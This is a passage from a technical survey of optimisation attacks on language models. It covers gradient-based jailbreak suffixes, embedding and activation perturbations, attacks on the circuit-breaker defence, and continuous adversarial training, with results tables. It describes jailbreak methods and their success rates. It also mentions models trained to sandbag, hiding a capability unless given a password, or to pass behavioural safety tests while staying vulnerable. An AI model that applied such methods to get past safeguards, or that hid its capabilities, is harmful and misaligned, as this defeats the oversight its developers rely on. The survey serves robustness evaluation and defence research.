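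Geisler and colleagues also let the length of the suffix vary by giving each token a second weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much the rest of the model can attend to it. A weight of 0 removes the token. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and returned to the best prompt so far whenever the search stalled for too long.

### Results on Vicuna and Falcon

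Geisler and colleagues tested the attack on 100 harmful requests and three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna 1.3, Falcon and Falcon Instruct. They ran everything on a single A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

| Attack | Success rate at 60 seconds per prompt | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
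| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

With 100 requests, the gap between 87% and 83% could easily be chance. The gap between PGD and GBDA is much larger, although their steps take about the same time. The main claim about GCG is that PGD matched its results up to ten times faster across the experiments.

The researchers attacked 25 prompts in parallel with PGD and divided the total time by 25 to get a time per prompt, so "60 seconds" means that the batch ran for 25 minutes. This is a fair measure for someone testing a model on many requests. An attacker with a single request wouldn't get PGD's 28 steps a second, whereas GCG can fill the processor with candidates for one prompt. The researchers also tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna with 50 of the prompts, but describe no similar search for GCG.

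They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals, so a harmless or nonsensical answer can count as a success. They didn't test deployed assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Ablations on Vicuna tested how much the variable length and the entropy projection contribute. The mean loss was 0.092 with neither, 0.085 with variable length alone and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so these gains may be noise. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. For one example prompt on Falcon Instruct, the projections reduced the number of tokens with non-zero weight at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. Even so, the search sometimes went many steps without finding a prompt that was better after rounding.

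One aim was to make attacks efficient enough for adversarial training. At a minute per prompt, attacking 10,000 prompts once would still take about 167 hours on one processor. The method has been more useful for evaluation, and researchers later used it to test small weight edits meant as a defence.

### Other ways to keep the search near real tokens

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, dropped the simplex and optimised the suffix embeddings directly, replacing each with its nearest token at the end. They added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between each embedding and the average embedding of all tokens. Real token embeddings cluster around that average, so the penalty keeps the search in a region where a token is more likely to be nearby. The penalty raised the success rate from 26.5% to 34.5%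 on Llama 2 and from 17.5% to 36% on Vicuna.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) keeps the simplex but replaces the step and projection with a multiplicative update. The attack multiplies each weight by exp(−η × its gradient), where η is the step size, then divides the row by its sum. For example, if the factors for the weights (0.6, 0.4) are 2 and 1, multiplying gives (1.2, 0.4), and dividing by the sum gives (0.75, 0.25). The weights stay positive and add up to 1, so the attacker needs no Euclidean projection.

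But no weight reaches exactly zero, and Biswas and colleagues added penalty terms to concentrate the weights on single tokens. They preferred this to the entropy projection because they had found that the projection left large rounding errors. They worked from the published description of PGD, so if they copied the reversed test, it may have contributed to those errors. They proved that the basic update converges for sufficiently smooth losses, though the proof doesn't cover the Adam version they used in the experiments.

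The two papers come from overlapping groups and give identical baseline figures, so one table can show both sets of results. The table covers 200 requests per model. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both labelled it harmful, one of them with a score above 10.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Regularised relaxation | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10% | 7% | 31.5% | 14.5% |
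| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 18.5% | 48% | 25.5% |
| Mistral | 45% | 38.5% | 60.5% | 54.5% |
| Falcon Instruct | 45.5% | 19% | 45.5% | 47% |
| MPT | 42% | 22.5% | 42% | 39% |

Regularised relaxation gained most on Llama 2 and Vicuna, while neither new method clearly beat GCG on Falcon or MPT. PGD's 18.5% on Vicuna is far below the 87% that Geisler and colleagues reported, but the model version, the requests and the judges all differ. Both groups gave every attack the same number of steps, which Chacko and colleagues set at 250. This puts PGD at a disadvantage because its steps are much faster than GCG's. At the speed in the original paper, 250 PGD steps take about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 14 minutes for GCG.

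Chacko and colleagues also tried suffixes found on one model against other models. Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 35% of requests to Mistral but only 8.5% of requests to Falcon.

### Scoring the answer instead of its opening

All these attacks lower the loss on an affirmative opening, but the jailbreak can fail even when that loss is low. In one example from the 2025 paper by Geisler and colleagues, a GCG suffix gave the desired opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model went on to write something harmless. A better optimiser wouldn't solve this problem, because the attacks optimise for the wrong target.

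The researchers instead maximised the expected harmfulness of the model's own answers, as scored by a judge model. They estimated the gradient with REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. The attacker collects several answers yᵢ to the current prompt x, gives each a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, and follows

Σᵢ (rᵢ − average score of the other answers) ∇ log P(yᵢ | x)

Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. Early in an attack, nearly every answer is a refusal, which provides little information to guide the search. The researchers therefore included the usual affirmative opening among the answers, along with the model's most likely answer, one random answer and, when available, a harmful answer from an earlier step.

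They tested the new objective with both PGD and GCG on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge.

| Model | GCG, usual objective | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, usual objective | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
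| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective helped in every case, though PGD gained little on Llama 2. Some of GCG's gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the same judge guided the attack and scored the result. This is less of a concern for PGD, since a different judge guided that attack. Comparisons between PGD and GCG are less reliable here because PGD could alter 50 tokens, half before the request and half after it, while GCG had a 20-token suffix.

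Generating and scoring answers made a PGD step take about 33 times as long and a GCG step about 9 times as long. Both slower versions still gave better results for the time spent than ordinary GCG on most time scales.

The researchers also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model to alter its internal activations. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and the REINFORCE version on 23%. Starting the REINFORCE version from harmful answers that the undefended model had given raised its success rate to 50%, but only on the requests for which they had such answers. Testing with ordinary GCG alone would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

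### Comparisons at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attacks, each limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Each attack optimises a 15-token suffix to make the model produce 10 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers removed any tricks specific to jailbreaking, so the comparison tests only the optimisers. The average loss over five models was 4.44 for PGD, 4.43 for GCG, 11.01 for GBDA and 11.21 for PEZ. The results confirm that PGD improves on earlier relaxations, but on this task it had no advantage over GCG, even though each of its steps takes less compute.

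Regularised relaxation came second from last, with 16.48, despite doing well in its own paper. Forcing random tokens is a different task from jailbreaking, and the researchers caution that a low-ranked attack isn't necessarily weak in practice. Settings also affect the results, and tuning them reduced GCG's loss from 4.43 to 3.26.

The attacks with the lowest average loss, 1.85, were designed by AI agents that could build on the existing methods. One of the two best attacks combines versions of a relaxation that gradually moves from weights spread across many tokens to single tokens. The researchers then tried this attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had adversarially trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. With full access to the model's weights, the attack made it output a chosen word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing attack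 after tuning.

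## Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations to test safety training

Someone who runs a model themselves can feed it any vectors, either as embeddings or between layers, so they don't have to turn an attack back into real tokens. Researchers use such attacks to test whether safety training has removed a behaviour or only made it harder to trigger.

### Optimising embeddings directly

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended between 1 and 20 free vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request and optimised them so that the model would begin with an affirmative opening. If x stands for the request's embeddings, e for the added vectors and y for the opening, one step is

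e ← e − α · sign(∇L(θ, [x, e], y))

This is a PGD step without the projection, with the gradient taken with respect to e. The researchers did not limit the size of the perturbation because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour, so the vectors don't have to stay near any real token. They did not change the request's own embeddings because doing so risked degrading the text of the answer.

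The researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. On Llama 2, an attack with 20 added vectors succeeded on 68.5% of requests if only the first response with the desired opening counts, and on 100% if any response collected during the optimisation does. The reported rate for GCG on Llama 2 was 56%. On Vicuna, the first-response rate was 93.3%, below the 99% reported for GCG, so the attack's advantage is mainly speed. It needed nine steps on average to get an affirmative response, and the researchers estimate that it is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens. A separate toxicity classifier rated Llama 2's responses as significantly more toxic under attack, but found no significant difference for Vicuna.

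The researchers also optimised one shared set of vectors on 130 requests at once and compared it with a fine-tuning attack on Llama 2 that used 100 examples. On the other 390 requests, 50 steps of fine-tuning gave a success rate of 88.8%. The shared vectors matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory. Longer fine-tuning might have done better, so the comparison mostly shows that the embedding attack takes little computation.

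### Recovering unlearned facts

Schwinn and colleagues then attacked a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4 and optimised the added vectors to make the model begin with affirmative openings that didn't contain the answers. An attack succeeded if the correct answer appeared at any of its 100 steps.

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
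|---|---|
| Before unlearning, one answer | 34.5% |
| After unlearning, one answer | 3.6% |
| After unlearning, 100 random samples without an attack | 27.8% |
| After unlearning, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| After unlearning, embedding attack and sampling combined | 38.2% |

The best attack also decoded answers from the model's intermediate layers, which gave it more chances. Using the final layer alone, it recovered 25.5%, about as much as simply asking the model 100 times, so much of the recovery came from repeated attempts. The attack did make each attempt more productive, as attacked answers that began with the desired opening were right 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for sampled answers.

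The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts that a model can't have learned elsewhere because they describe invented authors. The researchers trained Llama 2 on these facts and then tried two methods of making it unlearn 1% of them. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. The embedding attack raised the score from 0.28 to as much as 0.53 for one method and from 0.26 to as much as 0.54 for the other.

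### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that acts on the internal activations behind harmful answers. They retrain the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations and refusals. Let h be the original model's activation at some point in a text and h' the retrained model's activation at the same point. For harmful texts, the loss is

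max(0, h·h' / (‖h‖ ‖h'‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss reaches zero when they are at right angles. With h = (3, 4), for example, the loss is 0.96 for h' = (4, 3) and 0 for h' = (−4, 3). For the ordinary texts, the loss is the distance between h and h', which preserves the model's normal behaviour. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. The researchers applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

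If this works, a harmful answer turns into incoherent text or a refusal. Zou and colleagues expected the defence to generalise to attacks they hadn't trained against, because every attack that elicits a harmful answer has to produce similar activations. The table gives their attack success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
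|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Fixed directions added to activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Zou and colleagues also ran PGD on the images given to a vision-language model, with a budget of 32/255 per pixel and 1,000 steps. Circuit breakers reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3%.

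Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the embedding results because an attack with no budget should nearly always succeed, and its failure is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes:

1. They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, with signed steps.
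2. They started the added vectors from a sentence asking the model to follow instructions. The original attack had started from a row of x's, and the model often produced the desired opening and then continued with more x's.
3. They generated a response after every five steps, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. Adding the third raised it to 100% on both. The researchers hadn't tuned any settings. They checked 20 responses that the judge had labelled harmful and found one that wasn't, though other responses to the same request were.

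The original robustness claim therefore doesn't hold against embedding attacks. It's harder to say whether circuit breakers give any protection against them. Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without circuit breakers, but they didn't report how often a single response succeeded on those models, so there is no baseline to compare with the 57.2% and 51.7%.

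Circuit breakers seem to stop cruder edits to the activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance, but after circuit-breaker training the same edit made performance slightly worse (−11% recovered). Unlike a fixed edit, an attack that optimises new vectors for each input can adjust to the altered activations.

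### Projected gradient descent on hidden states

If the size of the perturbation is limited, the same kind of attack can measure how close a model is to harmful behaviour. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that behave alike in ordinary use but should differ on this measure. They started from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, all trained to refuse harmful requests. They trained a copy of each to keep refusing in normal use but to comply when a particular vector, with 6% of the average activation's length, is added to the activations at the middle layer. The training also pulled each copy's activations towards those of an openly harmful model.

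The altered copies passed the usual tests. They complied with direct harmful requests no more often than the originals, and a classifier that read their activations while they answered couldn't distinguish them from the originals. Simple jailbreak prompts worked more often on the altered Llama and Qwen but less often on the altered Gemma. The test used only 15 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance.

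The researchers then ran PGD on the activations h of one layer at a time, looking for the δ that made the opening "Sure, here is" most likely. They used an ℓ∞ budget of

ε = p × (largest absolute coordinate of h over the prompt)

with p set to 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5%. The attack took 10 steps of ε/4 and chose a separate δ for every position in the prompt. These budgets are less strict than they look, since a small fraction of the largest coordinate can be a much larger fraction of a typical one.

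To compare models, they defined a Latent Vulnerability Score:

max(0, S(y) − S(y')) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001)

S is a harmlessness rating from another model, y is the normal answer and y' is the answer under attack. If an attack lowers the rating by 0.5 with a δ of length 1, the score is 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72. If the same drop takes a δ of length 10, the score is about 0.21. The reported figure is the median over 24 requests. An openly harmful model scores near zero because its rating is already too low to fall much, so the score only makes sense alongside the model's normal behaviour. The score also depends on the scale of the activations and is best used to compare versions of the same model.

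A second, stronger attack perturbed the middle layer on 100 requests. It took 16 steps within an ℓ2 budget equal to the length of the vector used in training, without access to that vector's direction. The table compares this attack with random perturbations within the same budget and gives the vulnerability scores for p = 0.1%.

| Model | Success with PGD | Success with random perturbation | Vulnerability score |
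|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 3% | 1% | 0.22 |
| Gemma, altered | 54% | 0% | 0.56 |
| Llama, original | 9% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Llama, altered | 86% | 1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen, original | 48% | 12% | 0.08 |
| Qwen, altered | 82% | 7% | 0.22 |

PGD distinguished every altered model from its original. The evidence from the vulnerability score is weaker for Qwen because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The altered models also lost their safety behaviour sooner under harmful fine-tuning.

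The researchers built this weakness deliberately, so the experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss it but doesn't measure how common it is. They also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 requests. PGD succeeded on 2% of requests for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and on 23% for Qwen 2.5 7B. None of these rates was clearly higher than the rate for random perturbations. But Qwen complied with 16 requests when the researchers pushed its activations along a direction associated with refusal, compared with 8 for a random direction. One of the five models, which its developers had trained not to refuse, complied with most requests under any perturbation.

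The version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers scored 0% under every attack. This is consistent with Schwinn and Geisler's 100%, since their attack didn't limit the size of the perturbation and produced up to 20 responses per request. The 0% is also weak evidence for circuit breakers, because the bounded attack hardly worked on ordinary Llama 3.

### Random noise on embeddings

Random perturbations rarely worked in that study, but in October 2026 Dubey and colleagues reported that random noise could elicit unsafe answers from six open-weight models. They add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the prompt's embeddings, run the model, and try again with fresh noise if the answer is safe. The method needs no gradients, and its only setting is the standard deviation of the noise, which they chose for each model by trying several values on a small sample of harmful prompts.

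They eventually got every model to give an unsafe answer to each of the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the number of attempts they needed. The baseline is the share of prompts that got at least one unsafe answer in 20 attempts without noise. The size of the noise is relative to the length of the prompt's embeddings.

| Model | Baseline | Relative size of noise | Mean attempts | Most attempts |
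|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 206% | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 99% | 9.0 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 39% | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 220% | 1.4 | 8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 6% | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 240% | 1.6 | 12 |

SmolLM3 and Mistral answered nearly every request even without noise, so their results are weak evidence about the attack. The increase on Llama 3.1 is much more striking. On Qwen, noise succeeded on 93% of prompts within 20 attempts, compared with 95% for optimised embeddings. Continuing for up to 160 attempts raised the success rate to 100%.

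Noise did much better here than in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and repeated attempts can explain only part of the difference. Attacks on Llama 3.1 took a mean of 1.8 attempts, which implies that a single attempt worked more than half the time. The noise was also far larger, at about twice the length of the embeddings, whereas Jiang and colleagues limited their perturbations at the middle layer to 6% of the activations' length. When they used a random perturbation of 24%, the altered Qwen model's compliance rose to 92%. Refusal can apparently survive small random perturbations but fail under large ones. Dubey and colleagues' larger noise also often produced gibberish or answers in another language, which they didn't count as unsafe.

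### Forcing an output and revealing a capability

The main objection to these tests is that a perturbation with loose enough constraints can make a model produce almost anything, so a successful attack may reveal nothing about what the model has learned. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one input vector to make an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a chosen text with at least 99% accuracy. The limit was the same for old books, which were probably in the model's training data, and for fan fiction published after its release, but it was 792 tokens for randomly chosen words.

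The vector is large enough to store the text itself. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the vector could in principle specify about 1,900 tokens. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) generated hundreds of chosen tokens from two optimised vectors in a single forward pass, rather than one token at a time.

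*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the objection to unlearning. It counted how many free vectors had to be added to make a model output a particular answer from TOFU, a dataset of invented facts. Llama 2 needed 3.07 on average if it had never seen the facts, 2.95 after training on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector was also enough to produce 150 random characters. If an attack can produce an answer equally well from a model that never learned it, the attack's success doesn't show that unlearning failed.

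This objection is strong when the attacker optimises for the answer, as Chen and colleagues did. Schwinn and colleagues optimised only for an affirmative opening, so their vectors had no direct way to carry the name of Harry Potter's godfather. The name had to come from the model, although with many attempts per question some answers could be lucky guesses. Jailbreak attackers also usually specify only the opening. But the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so these successes show that a model will comply, but not whether it has dangerous knowledge.

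A small perturbation budget helps because it limits the attack's ability to force an output. With Jiang and colleagues' budget, the original Gemma complied with no more than 3% of requests and the altered model with 54%, so the gap reflects a difference between the models. But there is no general threshold below which forcing becomes impossible, and the same relative budget made the original Qwen comply with 48% of requests. Comparing a model with a similar one under the same attack is therefore more informative than the success rate alone.

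Another check is to try random perturbations of the same size. If they work as well as optimised ones, the model is fragile in general and the attack hasn't found a specific weakness. This matters because even a vector that isn't aimed at harmful answers can make attacks more successful. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), adding a vector meant to make Qwen 14B express self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. But random controls can't rule out forcing, because an optimised vector can make a model spell out a chosen 150-character string, which random noise would almost never do.

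Testing one perturbation on new prompts is a better safeguard, because vectors optimised on one set of requests can't contain the answers to another. For Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues' shared vectors, optimised on a quarter of the requests, worked on 67% to 90% of the rest, depending on how many vectors they used, which is good evidence that the vectors switch off refusal in general. In the Harry Potter test, vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions recovered up to 28.6% of the answers to the others, close to the 30.9% for the questions used in optimisation. On TOFU, shared vectors reached an overlap of 0.52 on unseen questions. Running the same vectors on a copy of Llama 2 that had never seen the invented authors would show how much of that overlap comes from guessing.

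## Adversarial training on perturbed token embeddings

Embedding attacks can also serve as the inner step of adversarial training. They take much less compute than a search over tokens, so running a new attack for every batch is practical. But most users of a chat model can only type text, so this training is mainly useful if robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to real prompts.

### Early work on accuracy

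Researchers first perturbed embeddings during training to make models more accurate. They worked mostly with BERT and similar language models, which classify text rather than hold conversations. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) added adversarial perturbations to the word embeddings during fine-tuning. The overall score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), the 2020 method SMART used embedding attacks to make a model's behaviour smoother, which also improved its results on new data.

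These gains in accuracy brought little robustness. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT to classify film reviews and attacked it by replacing words. PGD training on embeddings raised accuracy on one set of reviews from 93.5% to 93.8%, but it also raised the average attack success rate from 63.8% to 66.2%. On a second set, the attack success rate fell only from 62.0% to 60.5%. Training on real word substitutions reduced the rate on the first set to between 49.2% and 59.5%, but took about ten times as long as embedding training.

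### Training on adversarial suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, the first adversarial training method that clearly worked on a chat model. R2D2 uses real tokens and trains the model to refuse harmful requests that carry suffixes found with GCG. A full GCG search for every batch would be far too slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves eight of them at each training step, using five GCG steps. It also refreshes 20% of the pool every 50 training steps.

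GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the GCG search with PGD on embeddings, in a method they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). The training data pair each harmful request x with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A training step has four parts:

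1. Take ten PGD steps on the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely: δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log P(ŷ | x + δ)) ).
2. At the perturbed request, compute the toward loss, −log P(y | x + δ), and the away loss, log P(ŷ | x + δ).
3. Compute the utility loss, which is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, without any perturbation.
4. Change the weights to lower the sum of the three losses, with the toward and away losses each counting half.

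This attack is targeted, whereas the attacker in adversarial training on images usually tries to cause any mistake. The toward loss makes refusal more likely under attack, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the utility loss, the model could lower both losses by refusing every request. The training data contain seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

Suppose under attack the model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4. The toward loss is then 1.61 and the away loss is −0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.01, the losses fall to 0.22 and −4.61. The toward loss can't fall below zero, but the away loss has no lower limit and can dominate training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with this problem stopped answering harmless requests, so they set a cut-off, usually −5, below which the away loss has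 little further effect.

The budget limits the ℓ2 length of each token's perturbation to a fraction of the average embedding length. The paper's main text gives this fraction as 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3, although its list of settings gives 0.3 for the CAT runs on Gemma and Phi-3. All of these are probably too small to turn one token into another. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of average length are about 1.4 times that length apart.

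A variant called continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) needs no harmless conversations. It uses the same attack but compares the trained model P with a frozen copy of the original, P₀:

h = log( P(y | x + δ) / P(ŷ | x + δ) ) − log( P₀(y | x) / P₀(ŷ | x) )

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so training moves h towards 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, which means the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should be e², or about 7.4, times those in the original model without an attack. If the original odds were 5 to 1, the target is about 37 to 1. Exceeding the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original. A smaller β sets a higher target, and in the experiments it gave more robustness and less utility.

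### Results on five models

The researchers tested five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The last column gives the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
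| Phi-3 Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
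| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The paper's table labels the Zephyr result as CAPO, but the text and list of settings indicate that it is CAT. The text also gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2, while the table gives 60%.

Training on embeddings clearly helped against GCG, an attack on real tokens. It was less reliable against PAIR, which still worked on most requests to Mistral. Scores fell by less than 4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 0.2 to 1.8 points on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10.

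These attack success rates come from only 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The headline "100% robustness" for Phi-3 with CAPO means that three attacks each failed on all 40 requests, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The same model complied with 17.5% of the requests when the attacker preceded each one with 64 examples of compliance.

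An embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size still broke every adversarially trained model, which suggests that the training doesn't work only by hiding gradients. This result also means that CAT doesn't protect an open-weight model from someone who can feed it arbitrary vectors.

The attack in the inner step appears to be necessary. CAPO training without it lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3, a difference of one request in each case. Training with a single attack step reduced the rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps, though utility fell slightly more than with ten steps. One-step training of image classifiers failed badly against PGD, but the researchers tested the one-step language model only against GCG.

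They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from just four models, because with four points the p-value is 1 minus the correlation. All four were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The result suggests embedding attacks can help compare training settings for one model, but it's weak evidence about other models.

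### How much compute it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues state that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much compute as their methods, CAPO and CAT. They counted forward passes, which run the model, and backward passes, which compute gradients. One update to an attack takes 2,570 passes in R2D2, while a complete ten-step embedding attack takes 20. Training takes 165,632,000 passes in total for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The factor of 299 comes from the comparison with CAPO, and the factor for CAT is about 708.

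Both factors depend on how long R2D2 trains. The count uses the 2,000 training steps and 32 attack prompts per step in the project's code, but *HarmBench* gives 500 steps with eight prompts. With the *HarmBench* settings, the same formula reduces the factors to about 19 for CAPO and 45 for CAT.

The difference in processor time is still smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight A100 processors for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two for CAT, a factor of about 10. One likely reason is that a processor can check many GCG candidates in parallel, so they take less time than the number of passes suggests. CAT needs much less computation on any of these measures, but the headline factor overstates the saving a developer should expect.

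### Why the robustness might carry over to text

A suffix and an embedding perturbation both change the activations in the same later layers, and both succeed if they make the harmful answer likely enough. Training the model to refuse when its embeddings shift in the worst direction may therefore make it less sensitive to the shifts a suffix causes. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this, because the suffix lies outside the set of perturbations used in training.

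*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) analyses the question in a model simple enough to solve. A prompt consists of N examples followed by a query x_q. Each example pairs a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = w·xᵢ. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to infer it from the examples, an ability called in-context learning. The model multiplies every vector by an embedding matrix W and passes the results through one attention layer, without the softmax that real models use.

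During training, the attacker can move each example's embedding by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can move the last M of the original vectors by up to ρ, to simulate an adversarial suffix. The mathematical question is whether training against the first attack helps against the second.

The one-dimensional case shows how it can. If the inputs have variance 1 and there are many examples, the solution reduces to

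prediction = A · x_q · (average of xᵢyᵢ), where A = W² / (W² + ε²)

The average is close to w, so without adversarial training A is 1 and the prediction is right. With W = 1 and ε = 0.5, adversarial training lowers A to 0.8. The model then relies less on its context, so an attack that moves the examples changes the prediction by only 80% as much as before, but the prediction on a clean prompt is also 20% too small.

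For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. For a given W, a larger ε lowers the bound, but the effect is small until ε is comparable with σₘᵢₙ, because both are raised to the fourth power.

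The proof doesn't establish that CAT makes real language models robust. Lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and C₂ remains however large ε becomes. The analysis also replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound, and W may change when ε does. The model in the proof predicts a number, while real language models have many nonlinear layers and produce text. The theory therefore offers a plausible mechanism, but evidence that it operates in chat models has to come from experiments.

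### Regularising the embedding matrix

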